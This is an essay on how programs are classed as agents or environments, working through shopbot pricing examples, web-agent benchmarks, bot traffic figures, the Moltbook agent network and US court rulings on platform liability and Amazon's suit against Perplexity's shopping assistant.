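In the later *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1995), the softbot consults SABRE, an airline reservation system, and then assumes that it knows every fare between two cities. If it learns that a fare has gone up, it drops the assumption and checks again. The softbot therefore treats fares as facts that can go out of date. The paper doesn't discuss whether an airline might raise a fare because the softbot has asked about it.

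### A test that adds a second agent

Many programs act on a user's behalf, including spreadsheets, so *The Agent Test* (Huhns and Singh, 1997) proposes a stricter criterion. If a program is an agent, it should behave differently when someone adds a second copy of it to the system in which it runs. The second copy may have different goals or knowledge, but it must have the same design and abilities. The two don't have to communicate, and running more slowly on a shared computer doesn't count as a change in behaviour.

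A vehicle-tracking system passes the test because adding a sensing program helps the others confirm or reject the tracks they have proposed. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system whose parts read and write on a shared "blackboard", also passes. Mail-delivery programs, spreadsheets and simple applets fail. Some programs that find documents on the Web also fail, because two of them will bring the user two copies of everything.

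Huhns and Singh's test makes agency depend on how something reacts to other agents, which is a little odd. A softbot that found McAllester's address by an ingenious route would fail the test if it ignored another softbot looking for the same address. But Huhns and Singh call the test a filter and don't claim that it defines an agent.

The test also requires that nobody could have produced the change just by adjusting the environment. Suppose one softbot has copied a researcher's reports to the local disk, and a second softbot, which has to fetch only the reports that aren't already there, now fetches nothing. The first softbot changed the second's behaviour, but a person copying the files by hand would have had the same effect, so the change doesn't count. A TCP sender also fails the test, because radio interference slows it down just as a second sender does.

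Under this condition, Hearsay-II may no longer pass the test, because a person could also write on its blackboard by hand. It passes if the blackboard is part of how its programs communicate, but seems to fail if the blackboard is part of their environment. So the result of this test, like the others, depends on where someone draws the boundary between a system and its environment.

### How reinforcement learning defines an environment

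Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines the environment more exactly, as anything that the agent can't change arbitrarily (chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*). A robot's motors are therefore usually part of its environment. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. For example, someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

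At each step, the environment is in some state s and the agent chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and gives the agent a reward r, a number that the agent tries to make as large as possible over time. The function

p(s′, r | s, a)

gives the probability of each new state and reward after that action in that state. If the state records everything in the past that makes a difference to the future, then p describes the environment completely.

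An agent may not be able to see the whole state. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) includes a function that turns the state into an observation. For example, a shopping program observes the page a shop shows it, but the state may also include the shop's warehouse stock and its pricing rule.

The function p can describe a firm as well as it describes a vending machine, as long as the firm always responds in the same way. An environment in this sense may therefore contain agents that the learner does not need to treat as agents. How well this works depends on whether those agents change how they respond.

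### One shop with fixed prices and one that reprices

*Multiagent Systems for Internet Applications* (Huhns and Stephens, 2004) describes shopbots, programs that compare prices on pages designed for people. A shopbot downloads a shop's catalogue page, searches for the product's name, and treats the nearest text with a dollar sign as the price.

Suppose a program of this kind buys printer ink once a week, either from a small shop that always charges $20 or from a rival that always charges $24. The state is the pair of prices, the action is the choice of seller, and the reward is minus the price paid. Next week's prices don't depend on what the program does, so it should always pay the lower price.

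Now suppose the small shop changes its price weekly. It adds $1 after each week the program buys there and subtracts $1 after each week it doesn't, but never goes below $18. A program that always takes the lower price pays $20, $21, $22 and $23. Both sellers then charge $24, and the program buys from the rival. The shop's price drops to $23, the program returns, and the price rises to $24 again. From then on, the program pays an average of $23.50 a week.

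A program that treated these movements as random would have no reason to change its plan. But if it learns how its own purchases affect the price, the shop becomes predictable. Writing s for the shop's price,

s′ = s + 1 if the program buys from the shop, and

s′ = the larger of s − 1 and 18 if it buys from the rival.

The best long-run plan is to buy from the rival until the shop's price reaches $18, and then alternate between the two sellers. The average price is then (18 + 24)/2 = $21. The program saves $2.50 a week without a model of the shop owner's goals, because a fixed repricing rule is only a more complicated environment.

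But the owner can change the rule. Suppose the ink costs the shop $15, and the owner has noticed a customer staying away every other week and is considering keeping the price at $23 permanently. The table gives long-run weekly averages, assuming the program doesn't change its plan.

| | Program waits for $18 | Program always takes the lower price |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop keeps its rule** | Program pays $21.00, shop earns $1.50 | Program pays $23.50, shop earns $4.00 |
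| **Shop holds its price at $23** | Program pays $24.00, shop earns nothing | Program pays $23.00, shop earns $8.00 |

A program that models the shop as an environment can predict its price only from past prices. It expects the price to fall if it stays away, so it pays the rival $24 each week until it has enough evidence that the shop's price no longer moves. A program that models the owner as an agent who wants profit can anticipate the change, since the owner would prefer $8 a week to $1.50.

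But it can't be certain of the change. If the program is going to wait whatever happens, the owner earns $1.50 by keeping the old rule and nothing by holding the price. It is a Nash equilibrium for the owner to keep the rule and the program to wait, and it is also one for the owner to hold the price and the program to take the lower price. We can't predict which will happen from the owner's goal alone, because that also depends on what the owner expects the program to do.

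The agent model also does badly if nobody is monitoring the shop, for example because the owner set the rule two years ago and forgot about it. A program designed for an owner who responds strategically might then stop waiting and pay $23.50 when it could have paid $21.

### Ways of learning about a shop that learns

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort methods for dealing with other agents into five categories of increasing sophistication: ignore, forget, respond to target models, learn models, and theory of mind. In the ink example, a program that ignored the owner would treat all past prices as coming from one unchanging source. One that forgot would give more weight to recent weeks. A program that responded to target models might check which of a list of common pricing rules fitted, and one that learned models would work out the shop's rule from its behaviour. A program with a theory of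 mind would also consider what the owner expected it to do.

Under the first two categories, the shop is part of the environment, and under the last, its owner is an agent. The middle categories could fit either view, since a model of how a shop sets prices need not include a goal.

Ignoring the other agents is risky because, as the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, their changes come from their own learning, which has a structure that simple random models don't capture. An earlier overview, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), warns that a learner that assumes a stationary environment may never settle on a policy. It adds that such learners can still perform satisfactorily in practice, so the assumption is sometimes good enough to act on even when it's false.

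Economists and computer scientists long ago expected sellers to react to shopbots. Greenwald and Kephart (1999), in *Shopbots and Pricebots*, simulated "pricebots", programs that adjust a seller's prices. In *Shopbot Economics* (Kephart and Greenwald, 1999), cyclical price wars broke out in some markets when each pricebot chose the best price for the moment. A buyer could learn to predict such a cycle but would be less prepared for sellers that looked further ahead. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that sellers run by language models sometimes pass up a profitable price cut because they expect it to lower a rival's future prices. Sellers can already buy fully autonomous repricing from companies such as Seller Snap, Feedvisor and Aura, according to *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026).

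### When sellers choose prices to suit the buyer

In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) measured how much a seller's response could change the evaluation of an AI buyer. A language model chose between two subscriptions or bought neither. Each seller could add one of three markups and describe the same fees in one of three ways, from plain rules to quantities that the buyer had to convert, so each seller had nine options and the pair had 81 combinations. The buyer had help from a calculator in one condition and received the verified total cost of each offer in another.

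On the fixed menu, where all 81 combinations counted equally, the buyer with the calculator chose a best offer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 68.57 per cent for the buyer that saw the totals. It also left the consumer with a larger surplus, meaning the value of the service minus its price and a small charge for computation.

Ning then computed correlated equilibria to find which combinations profit-seeking sellers might choose. In a correlated equilibrium, no seller that is told its own part in a pattern of joint choices could gain by doing something else. In the equilibrium worst for consumers, their surplus was 32.92 units with the calculator and 53.06 with the totals, so the ranking reversed. A buyer that makes few mistakes overall can still be a good target if those mistakes come at prices that are especially profitable for sellers.

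No real sellers took part, however, and the reversal may not be robust. When Ning resampled the 48 scenarios and recomputed the equilibria, the advantage of showing totals ranged from −13.32 to 33.77 units. The experiment is good evidence for measuring sellers' responses, but weaker evidence for preferring totals to a calculator.

### Copied websites and live ones

Researchers often test web agents on copies of websites. WebArena, a benchmark from 2023, gives agents tasks on working versions of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a site-management system. These sites run on the tester's own machines, and the tester can reset them after a test.

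This fits the textbook idea of an episode, a stretch of interaction that ends with a reset. As Sutton and Barto define it, each episode begins independently of how the last one ended. Resetting makes tests fair and repeatable because two programs can face the same pages. It also means that a mistaken order costs nobody any money.

Resetting also removes much of what makes the Web a difficult environment. In the ink example, suppose a tester resets the shop's price to $20 after every purchase. The program that always takes the lower price pays $20 every week, while the one that waits for $18 pays the rival $24. Without resets, the first program pays $23.50 a week in the long run and the second pays $21. The reset erases the shop's response to purchases, which makes the worse program look better.

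A copied site also has no owner who might redesign a page, block a program or complain about it, and no other customers who might buy the last item in stock. A high score therefore shows that a program can do the tasks when nobody reacts to it. Tests on live sites can include those reactions, but they make programs harder to compare because a site may change between one program's test and another's. A short test may also miss reactions that build up slowly, such as a new pricing rule.

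Etzioni and Weld liked testing programs on the Internet partly because it was real, unlike a simulated world. A copied website is somewhere in between, since it has real pages but no people who react to what a program does. Some experiments add back part of that reaction. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), an AI buyer chose among products, an AI system used those choices to advise one seller how to rewrite its product description, and the buyer then chose again. For simplicity, only one seller responded, and only once.

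### Who makes a web request?

Bots made 57.5 per cent of the world's web requests, according to Cloudflare Radar figures reported in *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* (Shrivastava, 2026). Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said on 3 June 2026 that bots had overtaken people for the first time. He had expected this to happen in 2027.

The figure covers every kind of bot, including search-engine crawlers, security scanners and programs that check whether a site is working, so it doesn't measure how much traffic comes from AI. It doesn't count people, purchases or time spent reading either. Some requests also cause more work than others. Fastly, a competitor of Cloudflare, found that over 51 per cent of bot-related requests on its network had to go to the servers where a site's data is stored, compared with fewer than 9 per cent of human requests,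 because bots more often need fresh information.

The division between bots and people also depends on who is taken to act. Prince has compared a shopper who visits five sites with an assistant that might visit 5,000 for the same purchase. Suppose that 740 people each want to buy a camera, and one of them uses such an assistant. The other 739 make 3,695 visits between them and the assistant makes 5,000, so bots account for 57.5 per cent of the visits. If we count the people who want a camera, though, all 740 purchases have a human behind them, and only about 0.14 per cent involve a bot. (This is only an illustration, since a visit can involve many requests and most bots aren't shopping assistants.)

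In W3C's vocabulary, software makes all the requests. Nadia's browser contacted the weather server for her and requested the maps without asking her. Cloudflare counts requests like these as human because a person is using the browser. An assistant that visits 5,000 sites also acts for a user, but with much less direction. Somewhere between these two cases, people stop calling the program a tool and start calling it a visitor, and companies have already gone to court over which description fits a shopping agent.

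### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. The agents write posts and reply to one another, much as people do on Reddit. It has 1.6 million registered agents, which makes it a natural place to look for a population that acts together.

Moltbook showed little sign of this in its first months. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.36 million posts and 3.16 million comments from January to March. Only 174,458 agents were active in that dataset, and 93.5 per cent of posts received no reply. Where discussions formed, a few popular accounts attracted comments from others who mostly didn't interact with one another. Moltbook scored 0.41 on a measure of how equally group members take part, compared with 0.69 for 403 people in a study of face-to-face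 contact.

Lu and colleagues blame the agents' connections rather than their abilities. Their simulations show that connections matter, but do not show that larger groups always help. When 5 per cent of players started with a norm, it reached about 91 per cent of players if they interacted in pairs, but fewer than 2 per cent if they followed the majority in groups of three. In those groups, the norm caught on only when more players started with it. When 15 per cent did, it reached about 97 per cent.

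They also placed 22 language models in fixed patterns of conversation. The structural measures hardly varied between models, which is unsurprising because the experimenters had decided who would talk to whom. But under identical conditions, the share of agents that adopted a norm ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on the model, so the agents' own dispositions seem to matter too.

A shared norm would not make Moltbook a collective agent either. Drivers in Britain all keep to the left, but they have no common destination. Moltbook's agents have no common task, such as reaching the target sum in Riedl's guessing game, and Lu and colleagues didn't test whether modelling the agents as a single goal-directed actor could predict what they do. On present evidence, Moltbook is better described as an environment in which many programs post but few respond.

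The number of separate agents is also unclear. Lu and colleagues looked for signs of coordinated puppet accounts, such as duplicated text and synchronised posting, and found at least one sign in 66.1 per cent of agents. When they removed those accounts, the average discussion shrank from about ten participants to between five and six. Of the accounts with profiles, 35.2 per cent had a verified identity on X. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of a human operator, but an operator may have done anything from registering the program to writing its posts. If one person runs a hundred accounts that post the same message, we could count each account as an agent or treat them all as that person's tools.

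Reports of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, described the attacker variously as a company, a swarm and hundreds of agents. Grinbaum (2026) argues in *The Hermon Moment* that such retellings turn a complex process into a story with a protagonist.

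## Courts deciding who acted online

A court deciding whether a person or company is liable for something that happened online has to say whose act it is judging. In these rulings, judges have described the Internet and its services as agents, as collections of agents and as environments, usually without meaning to settle what they are.

### The findings in *ACLU v. Reno*

In 1996, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups challenged parts of the Communications Decency Act, a new US law that made it a crime to send or show indecent material to children online. Before deciding the case, *ACLU v. Reno*, three judges of the U.S. District Court in Philadelphia found that the Internet is "a network of networks", which connects innumerable smaller groups of linked networks, and that no single body administers it.

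The plaintiffs had put this more strongly. In a section of their complaint headed *Creation of the Internet and the Development of Cyberspace*, they wrote that no entity "controls, governs, or runs the Internet". They said the Internet exists only because hundreds of thousands of separate operators "independently decided to use a common data transfer protocol".

This describes a collection of agents. The description suited the case because the judges needed to know who could keep indecent material away from children, and nobody can do so for the whole network. But they didn't compare it with an alternative. The first 48 paragraphs of the findings come from a stipulation, a statement of facts that both sides had accepted. The plaintiffs and the government disagreed about the law, not about how the Internet works.

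The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions of the Communications Decency Act in 1997. Section 230, another part of the act, stayed in force, and US courts still use it to decide who counts as speaking online.

### What Section 230 does

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. Suppose a user of a review site falsely writes that a dentist drinks at work. The dentist can sue the user but not the site. If one of the site's employees wrote the review, the dentist could sue the site as well. A printed newspaper has no such protection and can be liable for a libellous letter it prints.

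To apply this rule, a judge has to separate what the service says from what its users say. This is easy with a review but much harder with a video feed, because users supply all the videos while the company's software chooses who sees each one.

When a feed shows a child a dangerous video, we could say that the uploader acted and the platform only carried the video, as a telephone company carries a threatening call. We could say that the platform acted by picking that video for that child. Or we could treat the feed as part of the child's surroundings, like a staircase, and ask whether the company built it safely. The company could still be liable under this third description, since people who build or own dangerous places can be liable for them.

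### *Moody* and *Anderson*

*Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024, concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could restrict users' posts and accounts. The platforms said the laws violated the First Amendment. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the justices sent the dispute back to the lower courts, but that the majority recognised a First Amendment right in how companies moderate content.

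The majority reasoned that selecting and arranging other people's speech can be a form of expression. According to Communications Daily's *Third Circuit Finds TikTok Could Be Liable for Algorithmic Feed* (2024), the protected activity includes presenting "a curated compilation of speech originally created by others". The justices therefore attributed the curation to the company, even when software carries it out. They did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply none of the platform's own content standards.

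Eight weeks later, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, used this reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok*. TikTok's "For You Page", a feed the company assembles for each user, had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the Blackout Challenge, in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She died attempting it. Her family sued TikTok, and the trial court dismissed the case under Section 230.

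The appeals court revived part of it, with an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. A platform that curates other people's posts is engaging in expression of its own, according to *Moody*.
2. If the curation is the platform's own expression under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230.
3. Section 230 protects a platform only from claims about information that somebody else provided.
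4. Section 230 therefore doesn't bar claims about TikTok's recommendation of the video.

The judges wrote, in a passage TeachPrivacy quotes, that the recommendation was TikTok's "own 'expressive activity,' and thus its first-party speech". But they said that if Nylah had found the video by searching, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's videos. On their view, then, the same video can reach a child through TikTok's act or through her own use of TikTok as a place where videos are stored.

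The argument is weakest where it moves from the First Amendment to Section 230. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* objects that a platform's right to arrange other people's posts doesn't make those posts the platform's own speech. In an anthology, the selection is the editor's work, but each poem is still the poet's. If a poem libels a neighbour, the neighbour's complaint is about the poem, and Section 230 exists to protect online editors from that kind of complaint.

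Anderson's lawyers replied, fairly persuasively, that by combining videos into a stream, TikTok told users they would find the stream interesting. No uploader had told Nylah that this video was for her. The claim was therefore about the recommendation as well as the video, much as someone might complain about both the author of a book and the bookseller who pressed it on a child.

McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, agreed that Section 230 shouldn't bar claims that TikTok's own design caused the death, but criticised the court's reasoning. Goldman (2024), in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, thought the court was holding the wrong party liable, and noted that the Blackout Challenge is older than TikTok and the Internet.

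### *M.P. v. Meta*

In June 2015, Dylann Roof killed nine people at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, including its pastor, Clementa Pinckney. Pinckney's daughter, identified in court papers as M.P., sued Meta, which owns Facebook. She in effect treated Facebook as a badly built environment, alleging that its design had helped to radicalise Roof by directing him to racist material. Her claims included negligence and strict products liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for dangerous products.

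In *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for South Carolina and nearby states, rejected this approach. According to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Claims Against Meta Over South Carolina Mass Shooting* (2025), M.P. had argued that she was suing Meta for "its own conduct" in designing a platform that spreads emotion from user to user because doing so is good for business. Judge Barbara Milano Keenan replied that "acts of arranging and sorting content are integral to the function of publishing". Section 230 protects Meta as a publisher of other people's posts, so it also protected the sorting.

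Goldman's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* quotes the majority's reason for refusing to judge the design separately. The judges said that M.P. could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without also showing that it favoured one type of content over another. A staircase with a missing step is dangerous whoever uses it, but a program that shows people more of whatever holds their attention is harmless if they like gardening. The claim therefore depends on the racist posts, which other people wrote.

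This is a serious argument, but a judge can't decide from causal dependence alone whether to call the upload or the recommendation *the* act. If the feed had shown Nylah a cat video instead, she would not have been hurt. If the video had stayed on TikTok but the feed had never shown it to her, she would probably not have been hurt either. So the Fourth Circuit is right that we can't explain the harm without the content, and the Third Circuit is right that we can't explain it without the recommendation.

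Although the two courts reached different results, both treated the sorting as something the company does, and neither treated the algorithm as an agent with its own responsibilities. They disagreed about whether recommending a post is a separate act from publishing it.

| Case | What the court counted as the platform's conduct | How the court classified it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moody* | Choosing and arranging users' posts | The platform's own expression | The First Amendment protects it |
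| *Anderson* | Putting a video in a child's feed when she had not searched for it | The platform's own speech | Section 230 doesn't bar the claim |
| *M.P.* | Arranging and sorting users' posts by algorithm | Part of publishing other people's speech | Section 230 bars the claim |

Meta's lawyers, Walker, Spencer and colleagues (2025), pointed out that the ruling in *M.P.* also rested on the court's finding that the complaint was inadequate under South Carolina law. M.P.'s lawyers, in *MP v Meta Petition* (2025), asked the Supreme Court to consider a narrower kind of conduct, Facebook's recommendation of groups for Roof to join. This is perhaps her best argument, because an invitation to join a group looks more like a message from Facebook than the order of posts on a page does.

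Other courts have mostly sided with the Fourth Circuit. A New York appeals court, also divided, held in *Patterson v. Meta* that Section 230 protects recommendation algorithms as publishing and the First Amendment protects them as editorial decisions, according to Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect* (2025). The ruling rejects the step on which *Anderson* depends, because it treats the same curation as the company's own expression under the First Amendment and as the publication of other people's speech under Section 230.

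In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, dismissed a suit over violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta had designed Facebook in a way that encouraged hateful posts about them. *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (Nelson and Berzon, 2026) held that Section 230 barred the claims, though both judges also wrote separate concurring opinions. Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026) reported in May that the Supreme Court had so far declined every request to resolve the conflict among appeals courts. The same software's recommendations could therefore count as the company's own speech in Pennsylvania but as part of publishing someone else's speech in South Carolina.

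### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Unlike the feed cases, in which a company's software selects what a user sees, *Amazon v. Perplexity* involves software that acts on another company's website at the user's request. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the Amazon store. Amazon sued in November 2025.

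The case depended on technical details that Smith (2026) sets out in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. When a customer asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser, which runs on the customer's computer, handles all communication with Amazon. McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) explained this arrangement to the appeals court in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, which supported Perplexity, and the judges adopted their description.

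Amazon also objected that the Assistant didn't identify itself. A browser normally sends a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software, but Perplexity chose not to use one that revealed the Assistant. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity made the Assistant's activity look like Google Chrome's, which left Amazon unable to tell whether a customer or the Assistant was acting.

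Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney thought Amazon could probably show this and granted a preliminary injunction, which stops the disputed conduct while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity accessed customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that a customer's consent was not enough if the website had prohibited the agent.

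On appeal, Perplexity argued that the customer was the visitor. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at the checkout without making Apple a visitor to the shop. It said the Assistant was "mere computer software" with no intention beyond what the customer told it to do. Perplexity also argued that access means entering a computer system, and that its own machines had never entered Amazon's.

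Amazon answered that Safari passively displays pages, whereas the Assistant acts autonomously and, in Perplexity's own words, "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Since Perplexity's servers chose the Assistant's actions, Amazon attributed them to Perplexity. It cited *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to go out through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop.

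The disagreement between Amazon and Perplexity resembles one over who has entered a gym. A trainer who goes in with a member's card needs the gym's permission, but if the trainer stays at home and coaches her through an earpiece, only she has entered. In this analogy, Perplexity said it was the trainer at home, and Amazon replied, in effect, that the member does only what the trainer tells her.

### The Ninth Circuit's answer

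On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit set aside the injunction. Judge Milan Smith noted that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, a word that refers to people and organisations. The court considered the Assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers. It decided that the customer had entered them with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not entered them by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. It rejected Amazon's claim under a similar California law for the same reason.

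Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't tell us whose tool it is. Perplexity's machines never contacted Amazon's, but that alone can't show that Perplexity didn't enter. If a thief takes control of a woman's laptop and uses it to log in to her bank, only her laptop contacts the bank, but we would surely say that the thief got in. The main difference from Perplexity's case is that the woman didn't ask for help, so the customer's request seems to matter as much as the route of the data. The judges left room for this view because they didn't decide whether, on different facts, Perplexity's control of the Assistant could count as entry.

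The causal test that Kenton and colleagues propose also gives a divided result. If Amazon moved its "buy" button, Perplexity's servers would work out a new click from the next screenshot, and the customer might never notice. If the customer wanted ink instead of paper, the whole sequence of clicks would change. The court attributed entry to the customer, who set the goal, while Amazon wanted it to look at Perplexity's servers, which adapted the means.

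The ruling is also provisional, because the court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. Shumaker, a US law firm, notes that the court announced no universal rule for AI agents and relied on how these particular machines were connected. A company whose own servers browsed Amazon for its customers might get a different ruling, even if the customers saw the same thing on their screens.

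Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then amended its complaint to accuse Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about its servers, and to rely on contract law. The Ninth Circuit had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Under contract law, it matters less who entered the store, because the customer has agreed to the terms. On 20 September, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, with a message that described the agent as the visitor and the customer as bound by the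 rules: access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable. A claim about what employees did themselves avoids the problem of attributing a program's clicks. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had dismissed some of Amazon's amended claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The ruling did not find that Perplexity broke the law. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the answer can differ between devices because it depends on which machine contacts Amazon and who controls that machine.

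### Legal attribution and ontology

The Ninth Circuit called the Assistant a tool without applying a test of agency. Judge Smith cited a definition of "whoever" that includes individuals, corporations and societies, and the Assistant is none of these. Whether it has goals or adapts its actions made no difference at this step. A dog that had learned to press the "buy" key wouldn't be a "whoever" either, although dogs are agents. A corporation qualifies whether or not Christian List is right that groups can really be agents.

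Some of the court's reasons concern fairness. Because the hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, judges resolve real ambiguities in it against liability, a principle known as the rule of lenity. Judge Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime. These are good reasons for a court to be careful, but they aren't evidence about the Assistant. If Congress had put the same words in a purely civil law, Amazon's interpretation would have had a better chance, even though the software would have been the same.

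The law often deliberately separates liability from action. A bakery may have to pay when its delivery driver hits a cyclist, even if the owner was asleep, partly because this encourages bakeries to choose careful drivers. Section 230 can have the opposite effect and relieve a company of liability for something it did. The Fourth Circuit held that Meta was immune from a claim about Roof's feed, not that Facebook had done nothing to the feed.

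The descriptions still have to fit the facts that matter for the question, so they are not arbitrary. In *Anderson* it mattered that Nylah had not searched for the video, and in Amazon's case it mattered which computer contacted Amazon's servers. In Abel and colleagues' terms, a law fixes part of the frame, and evidence can then show that a description within that frame is wrong.

Suppose the Assistant misreads a page and orders forty toasters for a customer who wanted one. It is still reasonable to say that the customer entered Amazon's computers, but much less reasonable to make the customer pay to return the other thirty-nine toasters, because Perplexity can correct the instructions its servers send and the customer can't. The Ninth Circuit left room for this difference when it declined to say whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws.
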